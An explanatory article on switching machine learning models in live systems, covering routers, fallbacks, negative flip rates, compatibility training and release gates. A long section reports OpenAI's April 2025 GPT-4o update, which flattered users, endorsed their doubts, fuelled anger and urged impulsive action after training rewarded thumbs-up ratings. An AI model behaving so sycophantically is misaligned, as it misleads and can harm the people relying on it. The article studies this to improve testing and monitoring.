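# Switching between machine learning models in a live system, and the risks of the change

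## What it means to switch models in a running system

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples. A model is live when people or programs send it requests and act on its output. Few live systems keep one model for long. A developer may replace an old version with a new one, software may pick among several models for each request, or a safety filter may pass a request to a weaker model. A *model switch* is any change in which model, or which version of its weights, produces a live system's next output. A *switching policy* is the rule for when to switch and to which model. Companies switch models to improve quality, save money or contain a risk, but a switch can also change a system's behaviour from one reply to the next in ways nobody intended.

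### How a request reaches a model

Most of the models the public encounters are language models, which continue the text they are given. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Two identical requests can therefore get different replies.

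Several layers stand between a user and the weights. The application, such as a chat window, builds a request that starts with the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer writes and the user rarely sees), followed by the conversation so far and the new message. The provider may use safety classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous content) to check the request before or after a server runs the weights.

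A model keeps no state between requests, so earlier parts of a conversation reach it only as text inside each new request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant, that the tool re-sends every earlier message and tool result each time. In an example from Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, one small code fix takes five requests, each carrying the whole conversation up to that point. A provider can therefore switch models between messages by sending the same transcript to a different one.

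Reprocessing the whole history on every turn would be slow and expensive. With *prompt caching*, the provider instead stores the intermediate results that a model computed for the beginning of a request and reuses them when the next request begins in exactly the same way. Those results depend on the model's weights, so each model has its own cache. After a switch, the new model must process the entire conversation from the start, which makes the first turn slower and more expensive.

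### What a version consists of

A *version* of a live model is the combination of weights, system prompt, serving software and settings that determines its output. Changing any of these can change the model's behaviour, but only a change of model or weights counts as a model switch.

Providers differ in how firmly a model name fixes the combination. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full model name such as claude-opus-5 always refers to the same weights, and updated weights get a new name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around those weights can still change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Other names can refer to different versions over time. In Claude Code, the short name "opus" selects whichever version Anthropic currently recommends for the user's provider, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

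OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made each kind of change in 2026. In January, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new system prompt that made one ChatGPT model more conversational by default. That month OpenAI also reduced the time another model spent thinking before it answered. It accidentally shortened a longer thinking setting too, and restored that setting on February 4. In September it fixed a fault in the software that prepares images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends that customers who send images rerun their evaluations, even though the model names stayed the same.

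That spring, Claude Code users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a line in the system prompt meant to shorten replies. None of them changed the model's weights. The same model name is therefore weak evidence that a system still behaves the same way, and a sudden change in behaviour does not prove that anyone switched the model.

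### The kinds of switch

In a *replacement*, a new version takes over all of an old version's work. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, for example, conversations begun on them continued automatically on newer models. The developer triggers a replacement, and does so often. OpenAI offers programmers the name chat-latest, which points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and it announced six new snapshots under that name between May 5 and November 24, 2026, about three weeks to two months apart. Customers can delay a replacement by using a fixed version, but only for a limited time. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. It gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired model fail.

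A *router* chooses a model for each request before any model answers. A shop's help desk might use one to send "Where is my parcel?" to a small, cheap model and a dispute over a broken delivery to a stronger one. The router chooses again for every message based on its content, so consecutive messages in one conversation can go to different models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes rules that range from a simple threshold to classifiers trained on records of which model did well on which question. OpenAI built GPT-5 around automatic switching in August 2025. By late 2026, it had stopped moving complex requests on the Plus and Pro plans from the fast "Instant" setting to a higher thinking level, though ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

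A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if the estimated quality of the first answer is too low. A translation app could have a small model translate a menu, then send a larger model any line where the small model assigned low probabilities to its own words. The designer sets the quality threshold, and a stricter one sends more requests to the stronger model. Moslem and Kelleher note that working systems often combine cascades with routers.

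In a *fallback*, the system changes models because the first one declined, failed or was unavailable. A subscriber to ChatGPT's $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro automatically gets a GPT-5.6 model instead, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Depending on usage, this could happen every week or never. Outages and safety classifiers can also trigger fallbacks. When a classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models and the system moves the conversation to an Opus model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back.

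A *handoff* is a switch in the middle of a conversation or task, after which the new model continues work it did not begin. Claude Code has a setting in which an Opus model plans a programming task and a Sonnet model carries out the plan, so the model changes each time the user enters or leaves planning mode. Users can also trigger a handoff with a typed command, as often as they like. The term covers any such switch, whatever its cause, so handoffs overlap with other kinds of switch. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, list upgrades, routing between providers and fallbacks as reasons a model changes during a conversation.

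Training can also change the weights of a model that is already in use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces output, receives a score for it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring output more likely. Researchers in the field call the model being trained a *policy* because it assigns probabilities to actions or words; this is unrelated to a switching policy. This training usually takes place away from customers, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, also does it in its live product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' reactions to its Composer model, turns them into scores, updates the weights, tests the result and puts it into service. A programmer who uses Composer all day may therefore work with several successive sets of weights under one name.

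### Discontinuity and drift

Since a language model draws its words at random, one odd reply after a switch proves little. The comparison has to be between distributions, meaning the full range of possible outputs with their probabilities. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the old version gives output y to input x, where x covers everything the model receives, including the conversation so far. Let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the new version. A *discontinuity* is a difference between P and Q for the same x at the moment of the switch. One standard measure of its size is the total variation distance,

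D(x) = ½ Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The distance is 0 if the two versions behave identically on x and 1 if they have no output in common. Suppose an assistant approves a certain refund request in 90 per cent of runs before the switch and in 60 per cent after it, and otherwise refuses. Then D(x) is 0.3. The value can be near zero for most inputs and large for a few.

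Gradual drift in the inputs differs from a model switch because the mix of inputs changes while the model stays the same. A tax assistant, for example, receives more questions about deadlines as the filing date approaches, so its average answer changes over those weeks, although it would still treat any particular question in the same way. Engineers can separate the two effects by running the same stored inputs through both versions several times each. The terminology is not settled. Khraishi and colleagues call a switch a "discrete change point" but use "drift" for its effects.

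In a busy product, it is hard to tell a distinct change from a general decline using complaints alone. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected different users on different dates. Each had a definite starting point, but together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

### Three sources of discontinuity

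Two models with similar average scores can make different mistakes. If each answers 90 out of 100 test questions correctly, they may fail on the same ten questions or on ten different ones. In the second case, the switch breaks ten answers and fixes ten others without changing the average. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips can occur even when the new model is more accurate overall. Models also differ in qualities that a test may not score. For example, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.7 noticeably wordier than its predecessor.

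The new model also inherits state that the old one produced: a conversation, half-finished files, stored data. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, much of this state is in the *trajectory*, the record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results so far. The new model has to build on formats it might not have used and commitments it did not make. An evaluation that runs one model from start to finish does not test this. The Claude Code bug illustrates how much the record matters. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software deleted all but the latest block of the model's reasoning on every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools, even though its weights had not changed.

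Finally, people and software adapt to the old model's habits, so a replacement can do harm even if it is better at everything its developer measures. Users learn which phrasings work. Programmers write code that expects replies in a certain form or sends settings that a newer model no longer accepts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not support custom values for temperature, which controls how random the output is. Developers also tune their own instructions to the model. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each release because every model behaves slightly differently. Its engineers wrote the line about shorter replies while preparing for the wordy Opus 4.7, but the line also reached users of older models, and one later evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Users can also become emotionally attached to a model. Anthropic publishes advice for people whose preferred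 model is about to disappear, and acknowledges that many of them value the experience of a particular model for its own sake.

### Testing a change and undoing it

Engineers have a few standard ways to detect a discontinuity before it reaches all users. One is the *shadow test*, in which they run a candidate model on live requests without showing users its answers. This poses no risk to users, but it cannot show how they would have reacted to the answers. The test is also limited in long conversations, because the candidate's replies never enter the history and it always continues from the old model's replies.

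A *canary release* sends a small share of live traffic to the new model first, so that a fault affects few people while engineers watch for it. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users or requests to two versions over the same period and compares the results. Both versions run through the same news, holidays and seasons, so drift in the inputs cannot explain a difference between them. Cursor used such a test for Composer, in which Jackson and colleagues counted how often the model's edits stayed in users' code and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. A *release gate* is a check that a model must pass before it replaces or joins the models in use. Cursor, for example, requires satisfactory results on a set of evaluations before it deploys any new weights.

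A *rollback* is a model switch that returns the system to the previous model after a change. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Rolling back quickly requires keeping the old version available, which uses computing capacity that providers want for newer models. A rollback restores the old weights, but the messages and files that the newer model produced in the meantime remain, and the old model has to continue from them.

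## Replacing a model with a more accurate one that makes new errors

Before replacing a model, developers usually compare the old and new versions by average accuracy on a test set, which does not reveal negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Software engineers call the loss of a case that used to work a *regression*, and machine learning researchers measure regressions by counting negative flips.

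### The negative flip rate

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the measure that much of the later work uses. The *negative flip rate* (NFR) is the share of negative flips among all test cases:

NFR = (cases where the old model is right and the new one is wrong) ÷ (all cases)

The positive flip rate is the share of cases that go from wrong to right, and the negative flip rate is the share that go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so the same gain can come from a few flips or many.

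Suppose the old model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 test cases (90 per cent) and the new one on 9,200 (92 per cent). If the two models' errors are independent, the new model fails on 8 per cent of the 9,000 cases that the old one got right, which makes 720 regressions. It also succeeds on 92 per cent of the 1,000 cases that the old one got wrong, which makes 920 improvements. The net gain of 200 does not show how many regressions there were. With the same two accuracies, there could be anywhere from zero, if the new model fails only where the old one did, to 800, if all its errors are new.

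Real models' errors are not independent, since the models are often trained on the same data and the same cases are often hard for both. Yan and colleagues therefore also report the ratio of the measured rate to the rate expected under independence. For two image classifiers of the same design, trained separately on the same photographs, the ratio was about 30 per cent. In the example, that would mean 216 cases newly wrong and 416 newly right, so the regressions would still exceed the net gain of 200.

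Some authors divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, rather than by all cases. For the 720 flips, the rate is then 8 per cent instead of 7.2. The difference is larger when the old model is less accurate.

### Early measurements, 2020 to 2024

Yan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two copies of a network called ResNet-152, which differed only in their random starting weights, were both 78.3 per cent accurate but disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. Replacing one with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2 per cent of the images (the negative flip rate, or NFR) without improving accuracy. Upgrading from the small ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2 to 25.9 per cent, but caused new errors on 4.9 per cent of the images.

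Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in text classification. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark and replaced it with several successors. The NFR ranged from 1.98 to 10.74 per cent. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger BERT was 0.35 percentage points more accurate but had an NFR of 2.82 per cent, about eight times the gain. On another task, changing only the random seed left average accuracy unchanged at 86.03 per cent, but the new model got 4.17 per cent of cases wrong that the old one had got right. Developers who retrain a model without meaning to change anything should therefore expect some regressions.

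*MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Apple researchers (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues), extended the work to models that generate text. It compared successive versions of the open models Llama, Vicuna and Phi after training each version for the same task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a described scene continues, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent. Its negative flip rate (NFR), the share of questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong, was 10.27 per cent. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 more than doubled accuracy on the same test, with an NFR of 2.47 per cent. Flips were most common where the two versions were about equally good, which is also where a developer has the least to gain from the update.

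A summary can't simply be marked right or wrong, so Echterhoff and colleagues counted any drop in a word-overlap score as a flip. By that measure, 49 per cent of the summaries got worse from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Two equally good models would each score higher on about half of the summaries, so the figure is less alarming than it looks.

### Newer language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that regressions persist in more recent releases. They tested five updates between open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points. But Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, which is 29 per cent of those questions and 12 per cent of the full set. On grade-school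 mathematics, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so some of Qwen2.5's correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a difference between single runs of two models may be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model every question ten times and counted a change only if it exceeded the expected measurement error, a method borrowed from clinical psychology. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 15.3 per cent of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions reliably improved and 12.7 per cent reliably worsened. Among the questions that reliably changed, the median shift was nine of the ten answers.

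Cacioli also tested how well single runs detect such changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. About a quarter of the questions flagged as changed had not reliably changed, and single runs missed 42 per cent of those that had. These figures are rough because the paper gives two different totals of changed questions for the Llama pair, but a developer who compares one old answer with one new answer will still raise false alarms and miss real regressions.

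Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used models including commercial ones as recent as Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With one fixed prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade in 55.8 per cent of cases on one data set and GPT-5 Mini in 35.6 per cent, so at least a fifth of the grades must have gone from right to wrong. With a different prompt, the same update improved agreement from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent. The size and direction of the change therefore depended on a prompt written before the new model existed. Since a grade one step away from the human one counts as wrong, some of these changes reflect stricter or more lenient grading rather than a failure to understand the passage.

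### When a more accurate model makes the team do worse

Regressions do particular harm once a person has learned when to trust the old model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with an online game, described in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid online workers decided whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective. An AI assistant called Marvin, initially right 80 per cent of the time, recommended an answer. The player could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always found the correct answer but earned nothing.

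A player who always accepted Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average, since the gains and losses cancel out. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. Its errors followed a pattern in the visible features, such as being wrong about blue squares. The designers assigned the true labels at random so that players could become experts only at judging their assistant, not at the task.

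Halfway through, after 75 objects, the researchers raised the accuracy of Marvin, the players' assistant, from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, Marvin kept the same type of error pattern. For a second group, the pattern shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Players in the third group then did worse than players whose assistant had stayed at 80 per cent, while updates without new errors improved the results.

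The payoffs explain how this can happen. Before the update, a player who knew the pattern perfectly would accept 80 of every 100 recommendations and earn 320 cents. Suppose the updated Marvin makes 15 errors per 100 objects, all where the player has learned to trust it. If the player's habits stay the same, 65 correct recommendations earn 260 cents and 15 wrong ones cost 240, leaving 20 cents. This is the worst case, and players in the experiment recovered as they learned the new pattern. They also saw the result of every decision immediately. A doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month would take much longer to discover a new weakness.

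Users may also not realize they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that even a simple notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure.

Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces updates that fit what users have learned. They trained one model on 200 examples and a replacement on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The replacements were better overall but kept only 40 to 76 per cent of their predecessors' correct predictions. A 25-fold increase in data is an extreme update, so these figures are a poor guide to how many correct predictions a routine release would keep.

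### Training a model to keep old successes

The simplest remedy, which Bansal and colleagues proposed, is to penalise the new model more heavily for errors on training examples that the old model got right. If L is the usual penalty for an error, the new one is

L + λ · [old model right] · L,

where the bracket is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compatibility counts. On their three data sets, a moderate λ preserved more old successes at little cost, but pushing further reduced accuracy. The same idea worked poorly for deep image networks. Yan and colleagues found that it lowered the NFR only from 6.4 to 5.7 per cent on ImageNet, and raised it from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species.

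*Distillation* transfers more information because the new model learns from the old model's scores for every possible answer as well as from the correct one. In the version that Yan and colleagues call focal distillation, the developer first records which training examples the old model gets right. The new model then trains on the correct answers, with an added penalty for scores that differ from the old model's. This penalty counts six times as much on examples the old model got right.

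An *ensemble* reduces flips without using the old model. The developer trains several copies from different random starting points and averages their scores or lets them vote. Errors peculiar to one copy tend to cancel out, so two ensembles disagree less than two single models. An ensemble of 16 networks needs about 16 times as much computing power for every request as a single network. *ELODI* (2022) tries to avoid this by training a single model to reproduce the ensemble's behaviour.

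Adding categories to a classifier can cause new errors, because the model may assign images from the old categories to the new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training. The model then has to separate the old categories by a wider margin to classify them correctly, and it keeps that margin when the developer removes the bonus. The model is also trained by distillation from two teachers, the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way. Compared with ordinary training, the error rate on the old categories fell by 3.7 points while overall accuracy barely changed, so the error rate on the new categories must have risen.

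Retraining a whole large language model is usually too expensive, so developers train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that fits a general model to one task. Echterhoff and colleagues start with separately trained adapters for the old and new models, then copy the new model's adapter and train the copy further. At each token, they move the copy's probabilities closer to the new model's if it predicts the right token, and closer to the old model's if it doesn't. The final system needs only the new model and this *compatibility adapter*, so developers can retire the old model.

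The table compares each remedy with the same update carried out without it.

| Remedy | Update and test | NFR without → with remedy (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.89 → 2.90 | −0.5 |
| Focal distillation | Same update plus more training data | 3.56 → 2.34 | −4.8 |
| Distillation | Small to large BERT, GLUE average | 4.57 → 2.91 | +1.3 |
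| Ensembles of 16 | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.89 → 1.64 | +3.7 |
| Ensemble of 5 | Small to large BERT, GLUE average | 4.57 → 3.63 | +0.7 |
| Margin-preserving training | More categories, ImageNet | 9.15 → 6.09 | +0.1 |
| Compatibility adapter | Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 10.27 → 6.10 | +6.6 |
| Compatibility adapter | Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school mathematics | 2.01 → 1.97 | −3.0 |

Making a new model compatible with the old one often doesn't reduce accuracy when the two are similar in quality, and can even increase it, perhaps because the new model combines what both have learned. The two large losses in accuracy occurred where the new model was far better than the old one. Phi 1, an old model, solved only 3.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve. Imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points and prevented almost no flips.

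### Old faults, and when a flip matters

The main objection to compatibility training is that it can preserve the old model's faults along with its successes. A developer can bring the NFR to zero by never changing the model. It is also hard to copy only the good behaviour. When Yan and colleagues applied distillation solely to examples that the old model got right, the NFR fell from 6.4 to 5.3 per cent. It fell to 2.4 per cent only when they also gave some weight to examples the old model got wrong, which teaches the new model some of the old one's mistakes.

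Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new model cannot give the right answer, it should at least give the same wrong answer as the old one, because users may have found ways to work around a familiar error. This argument is reasonable for a summariser that always omits dates, but poor for a lending model that underrates applicants from one district, because those applicants have no way to work around the error. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pass on an old model's biases, but they did not test for this.

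The NFR cannot settle such cases because it gives every flip the same weight. One more mislabeled dog in a photo album counts as much as one more dying patient missed by a hospital model. Flips can also cluster in particular subjects. Cacioli found that Qwen3 improved on economics, physics and psychology but declined on law, so a law firm could be worse off after an update that helps most other customers. Some regressions do not appear in ordinary tests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that lose the old model's resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Xie and colleagues suggest measuring regressions on a collection of critical cases. A developer could use this measurement to decide whether to release an update, with a stricter limit than the one for average accuracy.

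A flip also matters more if someone relied on the old answer. Users who have stopped checking a certain kind of answer, or whose software acts on it automatically, may act on a new error without noticing it. For a new customer, a negative flip is like any other error, and the more accurate model is better. People can also rely on a model for qualities other than correctness, as some users' attachment to GPT-4o showed.

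Review determines whether anyone catches the error in time. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to move off models their providers were withdrawing. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the application had failed silently. The old model no longer answered, but the software turned the error into an apology, an empty result or, in one dog-identification tool, the constant answer "Golden Retriever". One project's AI analysis failed this way for weeks. A negative flip typically produces a plausible wrong answer in the usual format, which should be harder to notice than a complete outage.

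Checking every output is often too expensive, so Sheng and Lu tested whether software could pick out likely flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, and send them to a human or back to the old model. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted flips well when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. It then ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82 to 85 per cent of the time. Without that information, which is unavailable in a live system, the figure fell to 59 to 63 per cent, where 50 is chance. They also simulated sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model in three updates. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one (three of 164 programming problems), stayed level in another and fell slightly in the third, because the old model also undid some of the new one's improvements.

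## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the checks it passed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. Counting negative flips would probably not have revealed it, because a flattering reply often contains no answer a grader could mark wrong. The new version had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with real users.

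OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared in late April and blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and described the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison (2025), in a note of the same title, found the first account thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

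### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, it trained a base model on examples of ideal replies and then used reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. These signals measure, for example, whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model.

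The April version combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier chats) and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give agreeable replies better ratings, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further. Memory made some conversations more sycophantic, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

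A small example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is

main score + w × approval score,

so training favours flattery once the weight w exceeds 0.5. If two separate changes each add 0.3 to w, the honest reply still wins after either change alone, but the flattering one wins after both.

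### The checks and the decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, using fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

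Experts in model behaviour then talked to the new version. Some thought it felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Finally, OpenAI gave the version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and positive user responses against the unease of a few experts. It launched the update because of the user responses, and later called this the wrong decision.

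The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that training had just rewarded. A sycophantic model would be expected to do well on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious personality fault and that users like 90 per cent of updates, faulty or not. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of a fault at 10 per cent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones, their unease raises the chance to 25 per cent. The real value of a tester's unease depends on how often testers complain about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI did not report.

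### Noticing the fault and rolling back

The rollout began on a Thursday and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, since a new prompt takes effect much faster than new weights. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The new version was in general use for about three days before the rollback began and about four before it ended.

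OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little reason to suspect a model switch. It is unclear how much harm the update did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on both accounts, argues that it worsened an existing pattern in which ChatGPT reinforced people's delusions. Its evidence is anecdotal, and its author did not know how often this happened. Many people remained fond of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in August 2025 and then brought back.

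After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

### The stages of a release gate

A developer can build a release gate in six stages, starting with checks that expose no users to the new model. *Offline tests* come first because they are quick and easy to repeat on both versions. They can detect the loss of a known ability, and they are good at finding dangerous behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, because the developer can write the dangerous request deliberately. However, they miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and they don't reliably measure how often a fault will occur in practice. Tests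 written for the old model can also miss weaknesses peculiar to the new one.

In *replay*, the developer takes stored conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each, and has the candidate model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Because the conversations are a sample of real use, replay covers subjects that no test author would have thought of and lets the developer estimate how often each fault will occur. It cannot show how users would respond to the new replies, or what they would ask of a model with new abilities.

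A *shadow test* uses today's requests instead of stored ones, so it includes new topics. If the candidate runs on the same serving software as the live model, the test also reveals timeouts, crashes and badly formatted output, which replay can miss. Like replay, it doesn't measure users' reactions. An agent's tools need to be blocked or simulated during the test, or the agent might send a customer the same email the live model has just sent.

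A *canary release* also shows how users react to the new model. If they often rephrase their questions, complain or abandon a task, that suggests a fault. A canary release is likely to miss rare failures and harms that take months to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. It can also miss a harm that users enjoy. OpenAI's A/B test in April was similar to a canary release in that it gave the new version to a small group of users. The test did not reveal the fault because those users liked the new version.

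A *staged rollout* then increases the share of users in steps, perhaps from 1 to 5 to 25 per cent, pausing after each. The larger groups reveal rarer faults, overloaded servers and problems that affect one language or region. A pause helps only if it lasts longer than the developer takes to notice a fault. OpenAI's update reached everyone in two days, and the company took two more to recognise the sycophancy. Stopping at 10 per cent of users over that weekend would have exposed about a tenth as many people, although with fewer complaints OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the problem.

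The last stage is a *rollback trigger*, a threshold that the developer sets before the release. For example, the system might return to the old model if the rate of flagged replies stays at twice its usual level for an hour. Setting the threshold early spares engineers from arguing about it during an incident, but the trigger works only for things that someone measures. OpenAI caught the faulty o4-mini because it was counting content flags, but it had no similar count for sycophancy. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a reasoning model read users' responses to find faults that nobody has yet named, which could give developers new quantities to monitor.

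### How many conversations a comparison needs

Small changes in common faults require a surprisingly large sample. Suppose that an A/B test compares the rates of bad answers in two groups, or *arms*, of n conversations each. If p is the average of the two true rates, chance alone gives the observed difference a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, known as 80 per cent *power*. For this, the true difference d must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the threshold for significance, and 0.84 more to pass it in 80 per cent of tests. Solving for n and rounding up slightly gives

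n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d².

For a rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent, p is 0.011 and d is 0.002, so each arm needs about 43,500 conversations.

| Rise in the rate of bad answers | Conversations needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,400 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 440,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 240,000 |

Real tests usually need more conversations. The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed in each arm rises from 43,500 to about 83,000. Grading errors matter even more. If an automatic grader catches 80 per cent of bad answers but also flags 2 per cent of good ones, the rate of flagged answers rises only from 2.78 to 2.94 per cent, and each arm needs about 183,000 conversations.

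Measuring many behaviours at once also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, a developer who checks 20 independent rates at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each rate at the 0.25 per cent level (5 per cent divided by 20) corrects for this, but raises the required sample size from 43,500 to about 81,000.

If a rare failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A canary release with no failures in 10,000 conversations therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In a product with 500 million conversations a week, that would still allow 150,000 failures a week. With a million clean conversations, the figure would be 1,500. That may be acceptable for mislabelled photographs,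 but a canary release of this size cannot rule out a rare failure that causes a death.

Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. To be almost sure of finding ten cases, they needed a sample that would contain about 20 on average. The lowest rate they could reliably detect in 700,000 conversations was therefore about 20 in 700,000, or 0.003 per cent.

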